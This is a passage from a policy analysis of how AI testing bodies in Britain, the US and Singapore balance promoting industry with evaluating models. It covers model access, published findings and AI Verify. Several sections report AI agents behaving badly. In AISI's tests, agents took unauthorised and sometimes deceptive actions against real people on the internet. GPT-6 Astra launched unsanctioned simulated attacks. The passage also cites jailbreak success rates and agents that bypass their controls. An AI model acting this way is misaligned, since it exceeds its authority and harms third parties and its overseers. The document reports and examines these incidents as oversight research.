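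That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers went first each time. In that case, the request might have concerned only the order of testing, but the order could still determine whether AISI saw a model before launch. If American reviewers use all 30 days that the June executive order encourages developers to give them, AISI gets the model on launch day or later.

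AISI lost access to new models under a British government that was using growth language at the highest level. On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, Burnham met Trump in New York after telling reporters that his pitch was as much about innovation as security and that he was looking for a "sweet spot" between the two. The White House may already have made its request by then, so his words had little chance of preventing it.

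AISI was also in a weak position to complain about missing some tests. In August it had disclosed that its own agents, during a cyber evaluation, had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work only in the week of 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It would not have run its most dangerous cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 for much of September even if Anthropic had supplied the model. The incident might also have made American officials more nervous about sharing models with AISI, though none of the reports made that connection.

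On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced the next day that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, but that is the time between two newspaper reports. Anthropic's refusal was public by 9 September, so the interruption with that company lasted at least a month.

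It is also unclear how much access AISI regained. According to The Indian Express, Narayan named only Gemini 4 Argon, a model from Google, which was not one of the two companies in Politico's report. He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, and ministers never confirmed that it had lost access more widely. OpenAI clearly kept cooperating, because by December AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model than the one in de Zoete's letter. The reports of the restored access didn't name any Anthropic model.

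NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal himself and credited a summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI can no longer take early access for granted and should do more work that doesn't depend on it. They suggest, among other things, that AISI help British testing companies become trusted providers and win contracts, though they accept this would take a political decision to widen its mandate. AISI would then have an industry to promote, though a different one from the developers whose models it tests.

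### Sharing before and after the British renaming

If growth language persuaded developers to share with AISI, different developers should have shared after February 2025 than before, or developers should have shared much more.

| Developer | Shared with AISI as the "Safety" Institute | Shared with AISI as the "Security" Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before release | Mythos and Fable before release, but not Mythos 5.1 |
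| OpenAI | o1, before release | GPT-6 Astra before release; GPT-6.2 Astra by December 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Little public detail | New research agreement in December 2025; Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were already sharing models with the institute, and Anthropic, which had been among the first to cooperate, later left AISI out. Google DeepMind is the best British example for defenders of pro-innovation framing, because it expanded its partnership with AISI ten months after the institute was renamed. In May 2026 a minister called AISI one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before deployment, according to Parallel Parliament. The minister was praising a government institute, and "engaged" could mean a full set of tests or a few meetings.

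Sharing probably did increase, but AISI's new name was a small part of what changed over those two years. AISI became better at testing. Models also became more dangerous, which gave developers more to learn from people with access to secret knowledge about weapons and hacking. Google DeepMind also uses private evaluators, including Apollo Research and Vaultis, to test its models (Google DeepMind, 2025). Those firms can't offer it friendlier treatment from government, so it presumably values the test results themselves.

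Mythos supports the same conclusion. Anthropic thought the model too dangerous to release publicly, and the earlier sharing example suggests that a developer in that position would keep evaluators out. Anthropic instead gave AISI access. It may have wanted help or independent support for its warning, and security experts did cite AISI's findings widely. A capable tester could provide both, whatever its name. This would also explain why OpenAI and Anthropic credited findings to the better-funded AISI and none to CAISI, despite CAISI's friendlier name.

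The threat of British legislation seems to have mattered less. It was strongest in 2024, when AISI's access improved, but faded while access continued. In July 2025, when asked about giving AISI statutory powers, technology minister Feryal Clark said that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, according to UK Parliament records. Anthropic shared Mythos the following spring. By October 2026, AISI was assuring developers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for them. It published this on the day Narayan announced the restored access.

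The two events may be connected. The White House and the companies might have been less willing to listen to a government that had just fined American developers, and Bloomberg contrasted Britain's approach with that of Brussels, which had regulated technology companies aggressively. Growth language could help keep them willing to listen without making any single developer more willing to share. But on the same day Narayan offered to require some reporting of AI incidents by law, and Britain still got the deal.

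In the public record, the US government's wishes have the clearest effect on access. Britain's tone stayed much the same from August to October 2026, while AISI lost access to at least one developer's models and ministers then announced that it was testing the latest models again. Transformer mentions an agreement between AISI and CAISI to share research and model testing, but this did not prevent the interruption. Tone may still affect smaller matters, such as how quickly a developer answers an evaluator's questions or whether it sends a model a week earlier, but outsiders cannot see these.

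### Refusals that stay private

Most of the evidence about voluntary access comes from occasions when a developer agreed to it. The public learned about Mythos 5.1 because a newspaper reported it and AISI's director then wrote to a parliamentary committee. If developers had turned down AISI or CAISI earlier, and neither side had mentioned it, the public record would look the same. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations has the same weakness, because nobody has published how many models it requested but didn't get.

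A developer can also agree to testing but restrict it. It might send a model only two days before launch, leave the safeguards on, or limit how many questions evaluators can ask, and a minister could still list it as a cooperating company. If pro-innovation framing leads developers to agree to more tests on worse terms, counting agreements would show the increase in tests but not the worse terms.

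Some of the US rules for voluntary AI testing are secret. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the administration's testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September 2026. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

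## Publishing unwelcome findings

Outsiders can read what testing bodies publish, although they can't count the models that developers withhold from those bodies. AISI has a much better record of publishing unwelcome findings than CAISI. In 2026 AISI published damaging findings about Anthropic and OpenAI models, and an account of its own staff's mistakes. Every model that CAISI has singled out for a public report since June 2025 is Chinese, and in June 2026 White House officials told it to stop publishing assessments.

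### The published reports

In the table below, "unfavourable" means a result that a developer would not want its customers to hear. Results on hacking skill are often mixed, because a model that can break into a network alarms the public but impresses buyers.

| Date | Published by | Model, developer and country | Main finding | Unfavourable? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AISI | Five unnamed models | Safeguards easy to bypass in all five | Yes, but nobody named | Unknown, since AISI named no models |
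| Nov 2024 | AISI and US institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, US) | Known methods could bypass its safeguards | Yes | Tested before release, published after |
| Dec 2024 | AISI and US institute | o1 (OpenAI, US) | Close to comparable models, better at some cyber tasks | No | Tested before release, published after |
| Sept 2025 | CAISI | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek, China) | Behind US models and far easier to misuse | Yes | After |
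| Dec 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI, China) | Best Chinese model so far, behind US leaders, censored in Chinese | Mostly | After |
| April 2026 | AISI | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, US) | First to complete a 32-step simulated network attack | Mixed | Six days after announcement |
| Spring 2026 | AISI | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, US) | Second model to complete one of AISI's attack simulations | Mixed | About the time of release |
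| May 2026 | CAISI | V4 Pro (DeepSeek, China) | About eight months behind the frontier, but cheap | Mostly | After |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) and V4 Pro (DeepSeek, China) | Level on cyber with closed models four to seven months older | Mixed | After |
| July 2026 | AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, China) | Well behind US leaders on cyber; safeguards did not stop attack work | Yes | A week after release |
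| Aug 2026 | AISI | Mythos 5 (Anthropic, US) and GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, US) | Unsanctioned actions against real people during AISI's tests | Yes, for AISI too | After release to some customers |
| Sept 2026 | AISI | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, US) | More unsanctioned attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models | Yes | Tested before release, published after |
| By Dec 2026 | AISI | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, US) | Completed AISI's hardest simulated network attack | Mixed | After release, for GPT-6 Astra |

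None of these reports came out before the developer had announced or released the model. When AISI or CAISI tested a model early, the developer got the results first and the public got them once the model was in use. The Kimi K3 report came closest to an advance warning, because Moonshot had not yet let people download the model and run it themselves.

In May 2024, AISI referred to the models it had tested by colours, such as Red and Purple, according to Longterm Wiki, and some of them gave harmful answers even without attempts to get round their safeguards. AISI was naming models by that November, before the institute was renamed, so growth language did not start the practice, and it did not end it either.

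### Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also fully took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, a task AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders, so AISI said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one.

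This report was alarming, but publishing it hardly tested AISI's willingness to upset a developer, because Anthropic had already said the model was too dangerous for general release and AISI's results supported that. The GPT-5.5 results weren't very awkward for OpenAI either. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives its pass rate on AISI's expert-level tasks as 71.4%, slightly ahead of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI could have used that figure in its marketing.

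GPT-6 Astra is a much better test. At its launch in September, OpenAI described it as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI had recorded about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra as with Sol. On 28 September AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol.

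Both results could be right, because AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters and a simulated hacking task is very different from ordinary coding. But AISI had publicly undercut one of OpenAI's main safety claims about its flagship model less than four weeks after launch. Four days earlier, news had broken that the White House had asked OpenAI to keep new models from AISI, which badly needed the company's goodwill. OpenAI went on sharing models with AISI anyway.

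That is one case, and outsiders don't know whether OpenAI saw a draft or asked for changes. Still, it counts against the idea that a testing body without legal powers must stay quiet to keep its access.

### AISI's account of its own failure

In August 2026 AISI disclosed that some of its tests had gone badly wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber challenge that its staff ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Some of the actions involved deceiving people, and in the most serious case a cautious human reviewer stopped the agent. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

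The staff blamed themselves for much of this. They had left internet access open, had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and had set up some tasks wrongly, so that the agents thought the challenge had no legitimate solution. AISI also admitted that it had been too slow to revisit an earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable, which had become outdated as models improved. It planned an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and in October it published two follow-ups, one on its security changes and one on why Mythos 5 had behaved this way.

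AISI would have found it very hard to keep the incident secret. People outside the institute had dealt with the agents, and AISI had to contact GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of the activity took place. In the earlier reporting example, an official who is likely to be found out makes the report regardless of the growth duty. OpenAI and Anthropic had also just disclosed their own incidents, which made AISI's look less exceptional.

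But AISI could have left out the names of the models, the badly set-up tasks and the outdated risk judgement, and few people would have known to ask about them. The disclosure is therefore good evidence that AISI is candid about details, but weaker evidence that it would admit a failure nobody else had seen. Its staff also tried to protect its reputation, calling AISI "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and describing the behaviour as exactly what it exists to uncover.

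Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 within weeks of the disclosure, but the White House request explains that better than annoyance at the publicity would.

### The letter to the prime minister

AISI's directors wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, and AISI published the letter, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the next day. Burnham had read MPs the passage about AI outpacing human control. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes two more passages, in which the directors wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

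The most awkward part for developers was about secrecy. According to Inc. Russia's summary (2026), the directors pointed out that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Governments could therefore learn very late what these models can do. Developers also decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often can't check whether they keep to their own limits.

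The directors were open about the weaknesses of their case. They didn't know when or by how much progress would speed up, and shortages of computing power or training data could slow it. Many of their figures also came from the developers, including the figure that by August Claude was doing most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February.

The letter took some nerve to write, but it was probably not unwelcome to its recipient. Burnham wanted a G20 agreement on AI, which he called the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency in 2027, and IT Pro reports that he used AISI's research to argue for it. He also wanted developers to be open about risks and let independent experts check them, so the directors' complaints helped his case. They proposed a mild remedy, which was to draft voluntary standards for the industry without any new law. The GPT-6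 Astra report is better evidence of independence, because no minister had an obvious use for it.

AISI has been less forthcoming when others choose the questions. In July, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce. Nearly two months later the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained that AISI had not confirmed the request until that week and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) told AISI's director that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". AISI was dealing with the incident and the abolition of its department at the time, so its slow reply is weak evidence that it was evading the committee.

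### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI published its first big report under its new name on 30 September 2025. Its staff had compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

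CAISI's testing of DeepSeek's models seems sound, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it as an advertisement, announcing that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. CAISI also counted downloads of DeepSeek's models, and did the same for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that December. Download counts are much more relevant to an industry's market share than to a model's safety, although a dangerous model does more harm if more people use it.

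Some of the evaluators' findings were not what Lutnick wanted to hear. In 2025 they had found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In May 2026, however, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so that nobody could pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI put the gap at about eight months.

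AISI tested the same model that summer and found a smaller gap. On cyber tasks, V4 Pro and another Chinese model performed like leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Both bodies may be right, since CAISI covered five subjects and AISI only one. If CAISI's staff favored American companies, we would expect a small difference in this direction, but two estimates can't show that they did.

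### American models as the yardstick

CAISI has not published equally critical reports on American models. It uses them as the standard that Chinese models fail to reach. The finding that American models answered 8% of malicious requests would have merited its own report, but CAISI published it only for comparison with the Chinese figure of 94%.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 that CAISI (2026) and AISI released on 23 July shows how a comparison can hide the more worrying result. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In another test, on 41 known software flaws, the American models achieved the most serious kind of attack on 20 on average and Kimi K3 on none. The American models were the more dangerous ones in these tests, although the testers had switched off the safeguards in the public versions. The text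 of the assessment doesn't name these models. A reader interested mainly in the race with China would find the result reassuring.

CAISI's mandate explains much of this. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. When its chief of staff presented its work in March 2026, the slides from NIST (2026) listed five focus areas, including the spread of AI through the American economy, the adoption of American AI abroad and competition with China. The closest to oversight of American developers was support for "the secure deployment of U.S. AI". If nobody asks CAISI's staff to report on an American model, the question of softening the report doesn't arise.

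Confidentiality is the best alternative explanation. Anyone can download the Chinese models, so CAISI can test them and publish the results without permission, whereas American developers share unreleased models under agreements that may restrict publication. But AISI relies on the same companies' goodwill and has still published critical reports about them, and CAISI's predecessor published two reports on American models in 2024. CAISI could also have reported on models already on sale, such as GPT-5, which it was testing anyway for its comparisons.

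### The instruction to stop

In June 2026 Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. The halt was to last while the government implemented the executive order on AI and cybersecurity that Trump had signed the week before. The Journal linked it to growing national security concerns after Mythos and other models proved able to carry out cyberattacks.

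Rivalry between offices may have mattered as much as security. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross wanted more say over testing. A White House national security memo from the same period named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI. The White House didn't explain the halt, but a spokeswoman told the Journal that Cairncross was protecting the American people while promoting innovation.

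Keeping some results secret is reasonable, because a report on which models are best at hacking is useful to hackers. But CAISI had been publishing overall scores without hacking instructions, and AISI was publishing similar scores for American models all year. The official reason also became less convincing. The administration said it had finished the testing framework that the order called for by early August, but the Associated Press story on ABC News reported in November that CAISI was still not publishing. Other parts of the order may have been unfinished, but nobody in government said so.

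### What continued

The Associated Press wrote that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research", which is a little too broad. The joint report on Kimi K3 came out about six weeks after the halt, and CAISI updated it in August. In October, under its new name, CAISI also published NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which it wrote with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.

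This guidance sets out ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents act without instruction and bypass their controls. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. For example, a developer should confirm that it has contained an agent before letting it resume work, and should notify the government. The advice is useful after a summer of such incidents, but CAISI addressed it to developers in general and did not assess how any of them had handled an incident.

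The same month, Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for businesses and governments, published a chemistry benchmark developed with CAISI. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports Scale's results for about 30 leading models. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best managed about 67%. They usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous, and they didn't become more cautious as the risk rose and the benefit fell.

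Those results are unfavourable to the whole industry, so the halt didn't keep every unwelcome finding from the public. But Scale announced them, and the figures it gave FedScoop were for the models as a group, so a customer couldn't have used them to find out which company's model was the least careful with chemistry. Scale also has private-sector clients, which gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing particular developers, although nothing suggests that this affected the results.

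### Growth pressure or White House control

Pressure for growth is a poor explanation for the halt. CAISI's reports on Chinese models were good publicity for American companies, and an administration that cared only about promoting those companies would have let the reports continue. OpenAI, one of the companies with the most to fear from a tough tester, was asking officials to preserve CAISI's power. David Sacks, who made the case for innovation, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models no matter who ran the tests, but the Journal did not report that he wanted CAISI to stay quiet. The instruction to stop came from officials who wanted to give security more weight, and it fits a White House trying to control information.

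Growth pressure explains the previous year much better. Between June 2025 and June 2026, CAISI was free to publish and produced three reports on Chinese models and none on American ones. Its growth duties probably influenced which models it wrote about, and then security officials decided whether it could publish. The one model assessment to appear after the halt also found that a Chinese model performed worse than American ones. AISI co-published it and might have released it anyway, so its release may be weak evidence of what the White House was willing to allow.

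The British record is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the critics' claim. AISI was still part of a department devoted to technology and growth when it published its Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 reports. The August disclosure, the Astra report and the letter came after Burnham decided to move AISI to the Cabinet Office. AISI still has some connection to the part of government focused on growth, since Byrne's letter shows that the AI minister now works for both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

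Anthropic and OpenAI are also easier targets for AISI than for CAISI, as the comparison with bank examiners suggested. Google DeepMind would be a harder test, because it is American-owned but based in London, and ministers like to claim it as a national success. AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 includes one celebrating a deeper partnership with Google DeepMind and none devoted to the flaws of a Google model. AISI may have covered Google's models in reports that compare several developers, or those models may not have been the most alarming. A critical report on Gemini would still be stronger evidence of AISI's independence than another one on Mythos.

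### Suppression that outsiders would not see

A minister who forced an evaluator to rewrite a report would risk the evaluator telling a journalist. Quieter ways to suppress a finding carry less risk. A manager can decide that a test isn't a priority, or send a finding only to the developer. Staff can hold a report back until a newer model has made it irrelevant, or publish an industry average without naming any developer.

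All of these also happen for good reasons. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST's news pages and the reports they link to give results for only about seven models that CAISI or its predecessor had singled out for testing. Most of the other evaluations probably involved confidential models or repeated tests, but some may have produced findings that an official preferred not to publish.

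AISI's record has a similar gap. It has published detailed reports on how well named models can hack, but none of the posts on its list since 2024 announces a biological weapons test of a named commercial model. That is probably sensible, because such a report could help people who want to build these weapons, but an official who wanted to spare a developer embarrassment would give the same reason.

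By the reasoning in the earlier reporting example, a growth duty would also remove middling findings and leave the dramatic ones. AISI's best-known reports mostly cover dramatic findings, such as the first model to complete a network attack or agents deceiving real people. Middling results may be missing because somebody suppressed them, or because AISI's staff thought few people would read about them.

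Insiders have reasons to keep quiet. The two former officials who described CAISI's new reporting line to the Associated Press asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. Cairncross's office refused to release documents about the voluntary testing framework, according to The Information. The office has a security argument for secrecy, but its director also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing.

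No one has publicly identified a case of AISI or CAISI staff softening a finding about a particular model. That is mildly reassuring, but such cases can take years to emerge. The FSA softened its letter to the RBS board in 2005, and the public learned the details only in 2011.

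## Singapore's IMDA and AI Verify: promotion and assurance in one body

Singapore's government gave AI testing to IMDA, which Parliament had created partly to promote the technology industry, so the promotional mandate came before the testing role. Britain and the United States added growth language to testing bodies that already existed.

### One authority for growth and rules

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) opened in October 2016, when the government merged two agencies that had developed and regulated telecommunications and media. IMDA's *Gearing for change* says the merger would help it protect consumers and foster "pro-enterprise regulations". The first function in its founding Act, quoted in Legal Wires' *Info-communications Media Development Authority Act 2016*, is to promote the industry's efficiency, development and competitiveness at home and abroad. Other functions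 are to regulate telecommunications and media services, promote the use of information technology and promote self-regulation "where suitable". The minister can give IMDA directions.

This mandate is much stronger than the FSA's old duty to have regard to competitiveness. It also has a firmer basis than CAISI's duties, which come from a commerce secretary's statement. But none of the listed functions is to regulate AI. IMDA's AI programmes are voluntary and probably count as self-regulation.

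In May 2024 IMDA designated the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, as Singapore's AI Safety Institute. IMDA sets policy and deals with other governments' institutes, while the centre does the technical work. The centre's S$50 million grant from IMDA and the National Research Foundation started in October 2022 and covers much more than AI safety. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, the centre's objectives include helping industry digitalise and strengthening Singapore's status as a trusted hub. Its researchers work at a university, which gives them some distance from the IMDA officials who promote the industry, but IMDA helps fund their work.

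### How AI Verify works

AI Verify, a set of free software tests and a long questionnaire, is IMDA's best-known AI programme. IMDA launched it as a pilot in May 2022 for models that classify or predict, and released the code to the public in June 2023.

Suppose a bank wants to use AI Verify on a model that scores loan applicants. The bank's staff run the software on its own computers, so the model and the customer data never leave the bank. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*, they first design the final report page by page or use a ready-made template, and the report's design determines which tests they have to run.

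The software tests fairness, explainability and robustness. For fairness, the bank picks the sensitive attributes, such as sex or age, and supplies cases with known outcomes, and the software checks whether the model treats one group worse than another. For explainability, it estimates how much each input, such as income, contributed to the model's decisions. For robustness, it feeds the model unexpected inputs and measures how well it performs.

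The questionnaire covers the bank's procedures. Each check gives an outcome, a step toward it, and the evidence that would show the bank had taken the step. One check is whether the bank has told the people concerned that it uses AI, and correspondence counts as evidence. The bank ticks yes, no or not applicable and can add an explanation. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, which IMDA and the foundation updated in May 2025 to cover generative AI, has 106 checks under 11 principles.

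| Principle | Checks | What the firm looks at | Software test too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 15 | What it tells people about the system | No |
| Explainability | 1 | Why it chose a model that is hard to explain | Yes |
| Reproducibility | 10 | Records of versions, data and outputs | No |
| Safety | 17 | Known risks and what it did about them | No |
| Security | 14 | Protection against cyberattacks | No |
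| Robustness | 10 | How the system handles unexpected input | Yes |
| Fairness | 6 | Choice of fairness measures and sensitive attributes | Yes |
| Data governance | 4 | Source and quality of data | No |
| Accountability | 14 | Who manages the system | No |
| Human agency and oversight | 9 | Whether people can take control | No |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 6 | Benefits to people and the planet | No |

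At the end, the bank gets a report with its test results and a list of the documents it says it has. Nobody at IMDA checks the answers, although the bank can hire an outside auditor to do so.

AI Verify's report contains no overall verdict. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that the toolkit "does not define ethical standards (i.e. no pass or fail)". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*, IMDA had planned to add recognised thresholds as testing matured, but an item in the 2025 version still checks only whether a model's repeated outputs stay within limits its owner accepts. At the launch, the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) warned that a system could go through the tests and still be biased or unsafe.

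Some of the questions are demanding, such as whether the firm has reported publicly on its system's accuracy and limitations and on the results of attempts to make it misbehave, or whether it has protection for whistleblowers. A firm can answer no to both and still have a complete AI Verify report.

### The foundation and Project Moonshot

In June 2023 IMDA set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary, to develop the tools with industry. It launched with more than 60 general members and seven premier members, who set its direction: IMDA itself, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company founded by Singapore's state investor, Temasek. Some members build AI products. Others would gain directly from more demand for testing, such as Ailantis, which wants to turn the behaviour of AI systems into insurable risk.

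Companies that make AI help decide how firms test it. This is not capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because IMDA invited the companies to take part and there is no evidence that they skewed the tests in their own favor. But their role makes it harder for the foundation to add a threshold that a premier member's product would fail.

The first version of AI Verify couldn't test large language models, so in 2024 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation released Project Moonshot. A firm can use Moonshot to test a model or application on standard safety and capability benchmarks, and to generate hostile prompts automatically to see whether the system gives harmful answers. The firm then gets a standard report (AI Verify Foundation, 2024). Singapore's AI Safety Institute has also used Moonshot in joint tests with other countries' institutes.

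### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

Self-testing leaves firms to judge their own systems. In February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation started the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which instead paired firms deploying generative AI with specialist testing companies. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to use at least one large language model or similar system and be in real use, or about to be. The testing had to be technical rather than a review of paperwork, cover the whole application and not just the model inside it, and be done by someone other than the firm that built or ran the application.

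By May 2025 the organisers had matched 17 deployers with 16 testers from around the world, in ten industries. They focused on applications because they thought developers and academics were already working on the safety of the underlying models, and because the amount of error that is acceptable depends on where a model is used. A hospital, for example, can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an office helpdesk.

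The testers learned that testing at scale requires using one language model to grade another's answers, but people have to design the grading carefully and check it against their own judgement. Sometimes a cheaper and simpler method worked. They also needed human experts at every stage, from choosing the tests to interpreting the results. "The technology is not good enough for us to blindly trust," said Shameek Kundu, who led the foundation, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*.

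Participants' requests included an accreditation scheme for testers. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that IMDA announced one on 14 October 2026. Accreditation might eventually give IMDA a mild sanction against careless testing firms, which it could refuse to accredit, but not against firms whose products fail.

#### The Sandbox

IMDA made the pilot permanent in July 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) sets out the terms, which are very generous to firms. Only the firm and its tester see the results, unless one of them asks to share them with IMDA or other regulators, and participants can choose not to involve regulators. Participants publish how they tested but not what they found. IMDA was also working on paying part of the testers' fees, and planned to consider whether the testing happened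 in Singapore.

This arrangement removes the dilemma in the earlier reporting example because IMDA's officials can't soften a finding that never reaches them, but they can't act on it either.

Confidentiality also changes which firms take part. In the earlier sharing example, a hypothetical £200 million loss from a damaging finding kept the developer from sharing any model with more than a 3.5% chance of one. If nobody else will see the findings, the developer loses only what it chooses to spend on repairs. If that were £20 million, it would share any model with less than a 35% chance of a damaging finding. IMDA's terms could therefore attract firms that are worried about their products, and those firms would learn the most. AISI, by contrast, keeps its results and can tell ministers about them.

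### Guidance on AI agents

In January 2026 Josephine Teo, the digital minister, launched a framework for AI agents at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It advises firms to limit what an agent can do and which data and tools it can reach, specify where a person must approve its actions, test it and control its access throughout its life, and train the people who use it. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes Singapore's approach as setting guardrails "while providing space for innovation". The framework is voluntary, but firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. IMDA updated the framework in May.

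In October IMDA added a starter kit for testing agents, drawing on work in the Sandbox and at the AI Safety Institute. CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* explains its four steps: identify the risks, design realistic tests, analyse the agent's logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. Testers should check everything the agent did to reach an answer, including which tools it used and whether it stayed within its permissions. IMDA consulted more than 20 firms, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. The kit came out after several months of problems with AI agents. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* mentions one that removed another customer from a waiting list while trying to book a gym class in Australia.

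The day before, IMDA had promoted AI to small businesses. It offered up to 10,000 of them six months' free use of a document-organising tool, and up to 1,000 of them workshops with Salesforce on using AI, including agents. It also listed more than 100 AI tools it considered credible. The Business Times' *IMDA expands digital support for SMEs* reports that IMDA aims to add AI to at least 70% of its pre-approved software within two years.

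Multitask theory predicts that IMDA will favor promotion over testing because promotion is easier to measure. Officials can count the firms that adopt AI and report progress toward 70%, and the minister announced that adoption of government-funded AI tools had risen 20% in a year. IMDA's figures on testing mostly count participants, and its confidentiality rules keep it from counting the faults that testers found. But promotion and testing could also help each other, as Carrigan's theory allows. IMDA chooses which products go on its lists and could make an independent test a condition of listing, which an agency that only tested AI could not do.

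### Judging Singapore by the five outcomes

Singapore's arrangement has been the most durable. IMDA is established by statute, its AI programmes have expanded every year or two since 2022, and none has had to be renamed for protection. However, the same party has governed Singapore since 1959, so IMDA has not faced a new government that wanted to scrap its predecessor's projects. By contrast, CAISI's troubles began with a change of president.

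IMDA is far behind Britain's AISI in access to models. The pilot and the Sandbox cover applications but not the underlying models. TechNode Global reported that IMDA signed an agreement with Microsoft in June 2026 that includes joint research on evaluating models and a white paper on how governments could get access to the most advanced ones for testing. This suggests Singapore was still working out the terms of access that AISI had been using for about two years, and was doing so with a company whose interests those terms affect.

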